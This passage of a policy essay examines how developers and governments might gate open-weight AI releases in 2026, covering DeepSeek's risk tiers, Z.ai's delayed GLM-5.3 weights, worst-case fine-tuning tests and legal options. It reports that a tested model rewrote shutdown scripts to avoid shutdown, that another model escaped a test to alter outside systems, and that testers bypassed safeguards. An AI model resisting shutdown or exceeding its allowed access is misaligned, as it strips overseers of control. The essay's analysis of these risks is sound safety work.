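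GLM-5.3 also does not show that an open Mythos Preview would have been harmless in April. By August, defenders had had 140 days to work on the problem, and Mozilla alone had fixed hundreds of flaws. The calm in August is evidence for the value of the gap if that work caused it, but evidence for Lambert's view if most of the work made no difference. Comparing attacks on organisations that had installed the new fixes with attacks on similar organisations that had not would help show which explanation is right.

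The sides also disagree about how much delay a restriction would cause. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so an American ban on publishing weights would leave them available. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, concludes that the United States should build safer open models instead. He proposes that the government commit tens of billions of dollars to paying developers whose open models meet set standards, and suggests that closed developers sell open ones the right to distil their models. Both measures would probably shorten the lag. The shorter lag would be worth accepting if the new models' safeguards survived modification and users chose these models over the alternatives. In July, AISI's view was that no current approach guarantees safety, although several together could reduce the risk.

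There is much less evidence on biology. The laboratory trial with novices is some evidence against Amodei's fear, but it did not cover skilled attackers or newer models, and nobody has measured the lag well. Someone who finds the hacking risk from open weights acceptable could still reasonably want a long delay for a model that helps people make pathogens, because society can recover and learn from a wave of break-ins.

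## Setting a developer's conditions for publishing weights

However the dispute over open models turns out, each developer has to decide whether to publish its next model's weights. A release gate is a set of conditions for that decision, written in advance. Developers mostly write these conditions themselves, although some laws now require testing or reporting.

If an open-weight model trails the frontier by six months, its developer can look up what closed models of similar ability turned out to do. If there is no lag, the developer's own tests may be the only ones anybody has run, and nobody can reverse a decision to publish.

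### Five steps before publication

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer should:

1. test the model without the filters and monitoring on its own service, because people who download the weights won't have them
2. test it again after altering it as a capable attacker might
3. compare the results with models that people can already download and with the best closed ones
4. leave the decision to people who can refuse and who don't gain from the launch
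5. choose between publishing the weights, delaying them, publishing a reduced version, and not publishing them at all.

Refusals interfere with measuring what a model can do, as SaferAI found with Claude Opus 4.7. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks, so the tests measured its ability fairly directly. For a model that does refuse, testers need a version with the refusals removed, because attackers will have one. The Next Web reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, so outsiders couldn't tell what conditions, if any, the model had met.

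Z.ai's results show why a developer should also test an altered model. Post-training alone turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 and more than doubled its ExploitBench score. Testing only the published GLM-5.2 would have shown less than half the score that someone could reach with its weights within about two months.

Few attackers have Z.ai's staff and computers, so a developer has to decide which attacker to imitate in its tests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes describing the attacker by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The developer would write these down before testing, as medical researchers register their analysis plan before a trial, so that it could not present a test that imitated a novice with one free week as covering a state laboratory.

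A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds to what people can already do without it. This measure makes sense for misuse, since an attacker gains little from a model weaker than one already on their computer. But small additions add up. That doubling came in two steps, with Kimi K3 in between, and took about ten weeks. A developer that compares its model only with the previous one will miss part of such a rise, so it should also use a fixed baseline, such as the best open-weight model of a year earlier.

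The people who approve a release will seldom have proof that it is safe. Zhang quotes machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month, Anthropic acknowledged that extensive tests could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Release conditions therefore have to specify what happens when tests are inconclusive.

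### DeepSeek's policy of December 3, 2026

DeepSeek's policy covers four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. The company approves hosting and open weights separately, so a model can qualify for DeepSeek's website and API but not for download (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026).

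The tests ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel reduce the risk enough, according to the Chinese technology site 智东西. DeepSeek tests every candidate for open release without the service's safeguards. It then places the model in one of three tiers:

| Tier | Ability in the area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
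| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Analyse how close the risk is to DeepSeek's red lines, apply strict safeguards (preferably ones that still work after publication), consider a staged release, and get the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | Document a safety margin below the red lines and get the committee's approval |

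DeepSeek sets the tier separately in each area, regardless of a model's overall benchmark ranking, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). This is a good rule because a model that is mediocre overall can still lead at hacking.

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek won't accept, and the safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk left after safeguards. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capabilities, according to the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技.

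DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the company may also invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek keeps the people who test models separate from those who manage releases, which is useful, but the committee still includes members from the product and operations teams, which have an interest in launching models. Giving outside experts a permanent vote would be a stronger check than inviting them when necessary.

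The safety margin is the weakest part of the policy. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and doesn't commit to publishing its full analysis. Each model card (the document a developer publishes with a model) must summarise the test results and give the reasons for release. Readers will therefore learn that DeepSeek found a margin, but perhaps not its size or how the company measured it. The published policy is also only a summary of DeepSeek's internal framework, according to the Beijing newspaper 新京报. 刘 doubts that companies will strictly follow their own rules when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

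### A recent DeepSeek model in the bottom tier

A week before the policy appeared, an outside group had tested one of DeepSeek's models in nearly the same areas the policy covers. DeepSeek paid for the work, but the testers designed and interpreted it themselves, and their fee did not depend on the outcome. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models in every area. Under the new policy, the model would be rated L1 in every area.

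The model could cause harm despite its L1 rating. It could help users find and exploit software flaws, though it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks. When attackers adapted their prompts to get past its safeguards, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. External guardrails recovered 18 to 47 points, but a downloaded copy lacks them.

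A developer that sets tiers by comparing its model with others should also set a limit for loss of control that doesn't depend on other models. A weaker hacking model adds little danger if a criminal can already download GLM-5.3, but a model that resists being shut down is a problem for whoever runs it, even if another open-weight model is more capable. In the assessment, the tested model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them, though Concordia AI urges caution about this result because the model often recognised that it was in a test.

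Concordia AI worked through an API, without access to the weights, so it could not measure what the model might do after an attacker had trained it further. The three conditions that 智东西 lists for L2 don't include such training either.

### GLM-5.3 under DeepSeek's tiers

Z.ai doesn't have to follow a competitor's policy, but the scores it published for GLM-5.3 show how the tiers would work in practice. KIberblick and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* give these figures, all from Z.ai's own tests:

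| Test | GLM-5.3 | Earlier open-weight model | Best closed model listed | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 84.5% | GLM-5.2: 77.2% | Claude Mythos 5: 83.8% | L3 |
| ExploitBench (exploiting them) | 54.4% | Kimi K3: 32.2% | Claude Mythos 5: 78.0% | L2 |

GLM-5.3 would need the committee's approval under either test, but it would need a documented safety margin only under CyberGym, not ExploitBench. Both tests cover the same area of risk, so whoever chooses the test largely decides whether the margin is required. A developer that wants to publish has a reason to prefer ExploitBench, and could also reasonably argue for it here because exploiting flaws is closer to what an attacker needs.

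A cautious developer could use the highest tier that any relevant test gives, which would put GLM-5.3 in L3. But the leading models score almost the same on CyberGym. GLM-5.3 leads Mythos 5 by only 0.7 percentage points, and if Z.ai ran all 1,507 tasks, chance alone gives each score a standard error of about 0.9 points. With scores this close, GLM-5.3 is L3 if the developer has to show that a model is clearly below the frontier to avoid that tier, but L2 if somebody has to show that it has clearly reached the frontier. The developer should choose between these standards before anyone sees the results.

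A model's tier also changes as other models are released. A hypothetical model that scores 50% on ExploitBench would have been L2 in mid-August 2026, when Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model for comparison, but L1 once GLM-5.3's weights were public. This is reasonable if GLM-5.3's release has already caused the harm, but it also lets one reckless release relax the conditions for every later one. DeepSeek's risk estimates are supposed to record cumulative as well as marginal contributions, which might account for this problem.

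L2 covers the range between the best open-weight model and the best closed one, so it shrinks as the lag between them shrinks. At zero lag, L2 disappears, and any model that improves on the best open-weight model needs a documented margin. This rightly makes the policy strictest when there is the least warning.

However, the definitions of L1 and L3 overlap if an open-weight model takes the lead. GLM-5.3 scores 84.5% on CyberGym and the best closed model scores 83.8%, so a new model scoring 84.0% would be L1 because it is below the open-weight leader and L3 because it is above the closed frontier. The higher tier is the safer choice. A developer can avoid the contradiction by also setting fixed thresholds, such as the ability to complete an attack on a defended network without human help.

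### What Z.ai did with two weeks

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios reported that Z.ai gave selected security partners access during that time through a tiered programme. According to ChinaTechNews' *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI believed that no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before.

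Sources disagree about when the delay ended. Some give August 25, but KIberblick reports that the weights reached Hugging Face on August 28, after an announced date had passed. The Chinese technology site IT之家 also dates Z.ai's announcement of the release to that evening. The later date fits the promised two weeks better, since it makes the delay 14 days instead of 11. It also adds three days to any lag counted up to the release.

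Z.ai and its partners reported 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects, including Android, Windows and macOS. More than 1,000 of the flaws were medium or high risk. The partners included Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security firms such as Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). That article appeared within three days of the launch, so most of the search must have come before the two-week delay, which was mainly useful for repairs.

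Two weeks is very little time to fix the flaws, which average nine per project. A large company might manage it, but a lone volunteer probably would not. Any flaws still unfixed on August 28 were exposed to attackers who had the same model that found them.

Z.ai also strengthened the model's safeguards by training it to reject malicious tasks and adding systems to screen risky requests and monitor its work. These measures mostly protected the hosted service, because only the training stays with the model when others run its weights, and Anthropic's testers later got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques.

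The licence also requires organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to have a safety review before they offer GLM-5.3 to others as a service, according to IT之家. This covers the largest cloud companies, which have reputations to protect and lawyers to read the licence, but criminals who download the model can ignore it.

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), while it held back the full 753-billion-parameter model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Flash came with the permissive MIT licence. Publishing a smaller model can be a good compromise, but the smaller model may keep much of a dangerous skill, so it should have to pass the gate on its own scores.

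Two weeks is enough to run automated hacking tests, look for obvious failures and warn the makers of the most important software. It is far too short for a laboratory trial in biology or for thousands of water companies to update their equipment. In the earlier illustration with 1,000 hospitals, 14 more days of preparation would cut later exposure by about 28%, but only if the hospitals are already installing the defence.

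A developer could make a delay more useful by ending it when the most serious flaws are fixed. Z.ai could have promised to publish the weights once the makers of the affected operating systems had shipped those fixes, with a final deadline so that a slow company could not block the release forever. A delay is also more useful when no other open developer is about to publish an equally capable model. Z.ai had no such rival in August, since Kimi K3 was far behind at writing exploits.

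### OpenAI's worst-case tests before gpt-oss

OpenAI had gone further a year earlier. In August 2025 it published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Before the release, its researchers trained a copy to be as capable as they could make it at dangerous biology and hacking, then tested it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

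For biology, the researchers trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They compared the altered model with other open-weight models and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged below its "High" threshold in both areas.

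The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3. Compared with other open-weight models, it might have added slightly to what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The gaps in scores were sometimes small. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model, according to Zhang. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot scored about the same, and the best models were within five points of human experts' estimated score. The marginal risk of publishing gpt-oss-120b was low partly because other developers had already published models of similar ability.

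This is a much better test than switching off a service's filters. OpenAI had more skill and computing power than nearly any attacker, so its failure to produce a dangerous model was good evidence about the methods of the time. It was weaker evidence about later methods, which matter because anyone can apply a training technique invented in 2026 to weights published in 2025, and the developer can't withdraw those weights.

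OpenAI also had a stronger closed model for comparison, one it already considered acceptable. A developer at the frontier has no such model. If its altered model beats all others in a dangerous area, the developer has to judge directly whether that ability is acceptable, and the test is much less reassuring.

### Making the weights themselves safer

When a model fails the gate, a developer could remove the dangerous ability and publish the modified model. The removal has to survive further training by people who want the ability back. Ordinary refusal training doesn't survive this, and researchers have tried three ways to make the removal last.

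**Filtering the training data.** A model can't recall facts it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested filtering by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. They removed text about biological threats by searching for suspect terms, then using a trained classifier to select which of the flagged documents to drop. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

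The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Earlier methods, which add safeguards after the main training, usually failed within a few dozen steps. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in the filtered models' unrelated abilities.

Those 300 million tokens are only about 0.05% of the original training text, so a richer attacker could keep training for longer. A more serious limit is that the filtered models could still use dangerous information when given it, for example through a search tool, and anyone who runs a downloaded model can connect it to one. A developer should therefore test a filtered model with web access, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

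Filtering training data works better against biological misuse than against hacking. A model needs specific facts to help with a pathogen, but GLM-5.3 became better at exploiting software largely through practice on ordinary programming and on finding flaws. A developer could not filter out everything that teaches these skills without ruining the model's ability to program.

**Tamper-resistant training.** *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) describes a method that rehearses attacks on the model during training and adjusts the weights to help the safeguards survive them. In principle, this could protect a model that has already learned something dangerous, so the developer wouldn't have to train a new one. But *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) reports that small changes to the tests could make such safeguards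 fail. If a model is dangerous without its safeguards, their surviving only the rehearsed attacks is not a good reason to publish it.

**Modular training.** AE Studio, a software and AI company in Los Angeles, and Anthropic have worked on training models in separable parts, aiming to concentrate dangerous knowledge in a dedicated set of weights that the developer can delete before publication. The developer could keep the complete model on its own service for vetted researchers, so that a vaccine laboratory, for example, would keep the abilities it needs.

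*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov et al., 2025) tested a related method for removing biology knowledge from a model trained on English Wikipedia. Text labelled as biology changed only the reserved weights. The method was more robust to labelling mistakes than filtering was, because weights specialised in biology tend to absorb unlabelled biology too. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many steps of further training as it did after a standard method for removing knowledge from a trained model.

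That model had 254 million parameters, and GLM-5.3 has about 3,000 times as many. Success on a small model is encouraging, but it isn't enough to justify publishing a frontier model. A search tool could also restore some of the deleted knowledge, as it can with filtering. Whichever method they use, developers should run the worst-case tests on the exact version they intend to publish and report how much further training the protection withstood.

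## Restricting open release by law

A developer that sets its own release gate can drop it when a competitor gets ahead. A law is harder to drop, and it also binds developers that never wanted a gate, but only where a government can enforce it. "Banning open models" can mean any of several legal tools, which bind different people:

| Tool | Whom it binds | What it can stop | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
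| Ban on using certain models | Companies and public bodies in the country | Dependence on a foreign supplier | Use by criminals and foreign attackers |
| Ban on publishing weights | Developers and hosting sites in the country | New releases by those developers | Foreign releases, leaks and existing copies |
| Mandatory testing before release | Developers that the regulator can punish | Release of a model that fails, if the regulator can refuse it | Dangers that the tests miss |
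| Export rules on weights | Anyone in the country who would send controlled weights abroad | Transfers of unpublished weights | Misuse at home, and copying of published weights |
| Liability for harm | Developers with assets that a court can seize | Some careless releases, by making them expensive | Harm from a model that is already public |

### Bans on using foreign models

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees' examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the owner of the coding platform Cursor. The committees compare the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE,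 which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and that later cost taxpayers billions to remove. They also warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways ordinary evaluations don't detect.

A ban on use could address those problems but, as Amodei argues, would do little to prevent misuse, because attackers are rarely legitimate businesses. A gang in another country wouldn't be breaking American law by running a banned model.

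In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) opposes banning open models in general but would outlaw any model that fails a safety assessment. He thinks governments could still enforce this narrower ban, because attackers have to download the weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on computers rented from a company such as Amazon or Google, and American law can reach all of these companies. He compares the ban to gun control, which he thinks has greatly improved public safety even though some criminals still get guns.

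The size of the largest models partly supports his argument. GLM-5.2's weights take up 1.51 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*), so few people can run the full model at home and many petty criminals would have to rent computers. But the day after Z.ai published the weights, nine providers were offering the model through one marketplace, and a criminal needs only one provider that the ban doesn't reach. Downloading a copy takes about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second, far less time than any government needs to test a model. A ban on hosting would probably hinder unskilled attackers but do very little against organised ones.

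In July, Uren wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) that the Trump administration seemed certain to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them. By mid-October it had not listed any open-weight developer over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). Zhou describes a mixture of procurement bans (limits on what public bodies may buy), technical barriers to distillation and support for American competitors. *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) reported on a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

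### Bans on publishing weights

A ban on publishing weights has the advantage of taking effect before anyone has a copy. But it delays the next open-weight model only until the best developer outside the government's reach publishes one.

The effect of a ban on open release depends on which country adopts it. Raschka puts the lag behind the frontier at release at 64 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 days for Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model. Under a ban in the United States alone, Moonshot could still have released Kimi on the same day, so the lag would have remained 64 days. If China alone had banned publication, the best new open-weight models would have come from developers like Amazon, and the lag might have grown by more than three months. An American ban would matter much more if an American company such as Meta were the first to bring open weights to the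 frontier.

An article on the law and security website Just Security argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will build on open models in any case, so an American ban would send them to Chinese models without slowing China down.

In the United States, a ban would also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but advises lawmakers to build First Amendment protections into any licensing system. American courts generally expect a government that licenses speech to decide quickly and allow a prompt appeal. Automated hacking tests could fit such a schedule, but laboratory trials in biology take months.

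A ban on publishing model weights would not stop someone from stealing a closed model's weights and posting them. The developer in that case would not have broken the ban, so lawmakers would need separate rules on how companies guard their weights.

### How export law treats weights

Khawam (2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce these risks, but only at the right chokepoints.

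The main American attempt to control model weights was a Biden administration rule of January 2025 that restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced models. The rule excluded open-weight models and closed models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, as King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* explains. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a LessWrong post, points out that this exempted most open development. Under the rule, a company might have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them for anyone to download. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

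An older exemption, in section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations, covers software already in wide circulation, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Export law can therefore restrict weights most effectively before they are published. The article quotes the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who calls weights "the actual technology item itself", so sending them abroad looks much more like an export than letting a foreigner use a chatbot does. In principle, the Commerce Department could require an American developer to get a licence before uploading its weights. This would amount to a publication ban and face the same constitutional challenge.

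The department can also restrict what foreign developers need to build their next model. For example, it limited Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Even a perfect export rule would do little about people who misuse an open model inside the country, as another article in Just Security notes.

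### The American order of June 12, 2026

The American government's most forceful use of export law on AI models was against closed ones, and an open-weight release followed within days:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected defenders |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department requires a licence for foreign access to both; Anthropic shuts them off for everyone |
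| June 13 | Z.ai opens GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service |
| June 16 | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2's weights |
| June 26 | The department exempts "certain trusted partners" using Mythos 5 |
| June 30 | The department lifts the controls; Anthropic restores Fable 5 the next day |

The American dates come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Willison gives both dates for GLM-5.2, and NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2* (2026) confirms the second.

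The order required Anthropic to get a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of the two models, rather than forbidding foreign access outright. The requirement covered transfers to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

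Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department had sent private letters of this kind to chip exporters fairly regularly, but never one this broad. The department cited its power to set interim controls on emerging technology and a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown finds it novel both to treat a model as a controlled item and to treat remote use of it as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had held that remote access to software was not an export. On June 23 a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

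The order ended worldwide access to two closed models in one evening, but no US order could recall the weights that Z.ai published four days later.

The order probably added little security too. It followed a report that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government lifted the controls after the company added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, takes the reversal as evidence that such a restriction is hard to sustain while others offer comparable abilities.

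However, GLM-5.2 was no substitute for Fable 5. On a test of preparing business documents, GLM-5.2 scored 1,266 and Fable 5 scored 1,587, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. On the usual Elo scale for such scores, GLM-5.2 would win about 14% of comparisons with Fable 5. It also trailed the frontier in hacking by at least four months. GLM-5.3 still hadn't matched Mythos 5's skill at writing exploits in late August, so the controls could have kept that skill from most foreigners for longer than ten weeks if they had stayed in place.

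The timing doesn't show that the order caused the release either. Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 before June 12, though the news may have influenced the launch date.

Restricting a closed model keeps an ability scarce only until an open-weight model has it too, so if open-weight models don't lag behind closed ones, the restriction achieves nothing. Anthropic has proposed judging jailbreaks partly by how much they let a user do beyond what widely available tools already allow. Governments could apply the same test before restricting a model.

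### Testing laws and the models they leave out

In the July statement that Anthropic published, Amodei supports mandatory tests for both open and closed models. He also welcomed industry proposals to exempt weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities. As of August 2026, the White House's voluntary reviews apparently excluded open-weight models. MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association.

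Meta's plans show why this exclusion makes little sense. An outside tester set up a security test wrongly, which let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet and alter another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that publishing the weights is no reason to test the new version less rigorously. If anything, it should face stricter tests, because Meta can still correct a closed model after a mistake.

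Testers can remove an open model's safeguards themselves and measure what it can do, as OpenAI did before it published gpt-oss. This answers the common objection that testing open models is pointless because users can remove the safeguards. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, for example, asked a Chinese open-weight model without its guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and got an answer, though this doesn't prove the instructions would work. MacCarthy's reply to the objection, that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, is weaker.

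Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Their other provisions would affect open weights differently:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. This suits open weights best, because a refusal still works at that point.
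- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a developer might not know in advance what would get its model blocked.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see a model well before publication. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If AI's hacking ability keeps doubling every four months, as the British government has estimated, it would grow about 23-fold in that time.

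*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that combined a power to block models with a duty of care for AI companies. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, whereas none of the December proposals would override stronger state laws.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already covers open-weight models. It exempts open-source developers from some paperwork unless their model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. A voluntary code of practice, completed in July 2025, advises developers of open and closed models to adopt core safety measures before release. Özcan and colleagues explain that, because developers can't easily monitor published weights, the code encourages them to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings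 to downstream users. The Act also applies to foreign developers that put a model on the European market, but a developer can stay out of that market and still publish weights that Europeans can download.

### Making developers pay for harm

Liability lets a government influence releases without approving each one. A developer that expects to pay for damage its model causes has a reason to test carefully, even if regulators don't know which tests to require.

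The main weakness of liability is that a company can't pay more than it has. In a hypothetical case, publishing a model carries a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, so the expected damage is $1 billion. A developer with only $5 billion would have an expected bill of $50 million, a twentieth of that amount. Compulsory insurance could cover part of the difference if insurers could price the risk. An American court would also struggle to collect from a Chinese developer with no assets in the United States.

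Courts would have to decide who is responsible when a criminal changes a downloaded model and uses it to attack someone. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That rule applies more clearly to an agent that breaks out of a test than to a model that does what a criminal asks.

Heavy liability could also discourage useful open releases. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbour for open weights. A safe harbour normally protects a company from certain legal claims if it meets certain conditions. If one condition were worst-case testing before publication, the safe harbour would at least reward developers who do that testing.

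### China's draft export rules

Chinese rules could affect the lag more than American rules, because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Özcan and colleagues found that China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover open and closed models but focus on content, intellectual property and users' rights. According to The Next Web, Graham Webster of Stanford notes that Chinese regulation targets political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse.

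On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. This is almost the opposite of the American order in June, which treated remote use as an export. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and it would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

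The simplified licence could matter a great deal for safety if it applies when a developer first publishes a model's weights, because Chinese officials could then routinely ask for test results. The commerce ministry names preventing misuse as one of its aims. But a licence that officials grant automatically wouldn't prevent misuse, and the exemption for public technology means that the rules can't prevent it after publication.

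### Whether the United States and China could agree on common tests

The American and Chinese governments would both lose from a terrorist attack that a model made possible, whichever country built the model. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese members of an unofficial dialogue, Chan warns of "safety arbitrage", in which attackers pick the least restrictive models in either country. He proposes common safety guidelines, exchanges of information about attackers and an emergency line between the governments.

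Qi Haotian, writing from the Chinese side of the dialogue, agrees that cooperation is achievable if it deals with specific dangers, proceeds in small steps and doesn't hold back development. MacCarthy adds that the two countries already work together against child-abuse networks and online scam centres. In August he expected them to begin talks on AI safety in September.

Chan's guidelines mainly concern what a model refuses to do, which helps little once users can remove the refusals. For open-weight models, the two governments would have to agree on which abilities to measure and what limit to set for each.

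Distrust is a large obstacle. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee describe open-weight distribution as a Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and their report has an annex on Z.ai and the Chinese army's Cyberspace Force. Chinese officials could see American tests as another attempt, like the chip controls, to slow their companies. Michael O'Hanlon, one of the American participants, points out that computers and biological laboratories lack the large physical footprint that makes other weapons easier to monitor, and that a verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention has been hard to achieve.

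The tests are also hard to share. If the two countries exchanged their hardest questions, developers could train their models on them. Good hacking tests would also reveal what each side knows about breaking into computers, which both governments do.

An agreement would most likely start with biology, since neither government could keep a pandemic out of its own country. Amodei also thinks limited cooperation against AI-enabled biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest. The two governments could agree on which abilities to test and the level at which developers must withhold weights. Each country's institute could then test models with its own private questions and report the results. Cheating would be easier to catch than with secret models, because either side can test an open-weight model after its release. By then it is too late to stop that model, but a government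 that expected its false reports to be exposed would have some reason to be honest.

An agreement on hacking looks much less likely. The American government leaves open models out of its own reviews, so it is also in a weak position to ask China to test them. MacCarthy would require any model sold in the United States to comply with American safety rules, which would give Chinese companies a commercial reason to cooperate. That would work better on companies that earn money from American customers than on those that only give their weights away.

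### What a law would need at zero lag

If open-weight models reach the frontier with no lag, a law restricting their release has to be in force before the developer finishes the model, with testers already hired and private tests already written. A law that takes effect in 18 months would be too late for a model due next spring.

Developers would have to keep the weights private until the required tests were complete. The regulator would need a deadline so it couldn't block a model just by working slowly. For hacking tests, the week that the institutes needed for Kimi K3 and the month they needed for GLM-5.2 are realistic starting points, provided the testers also have time to remove the safeguards and train the model further. For biology, the law would have to rely on automated tests and expert judgement, because laboratory trials are too slow.

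The law, like a developer's own release gate, needs a rule for inconclusive tests. Refusing publication makes sense when the possible harm is a pandemic and no defence is ready. When the danger is ordinary computer crime, the regulator could allow publication after a short delay for repairs. Most models would fall well below any such threshold and should need only a quick check.

A law restricting open release would have to cover every developer near the frontier, which in 2026 means at least those in the United States and China. If it covered only one country, it might still delay a particular model, but defenders would have to plan as though the next one could appear at any time. The regulator should also review each refusal to permit a release every few months, since withholding a model does little good once someone else has published an equally dangerous one.

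## Controlling training compute instead of release

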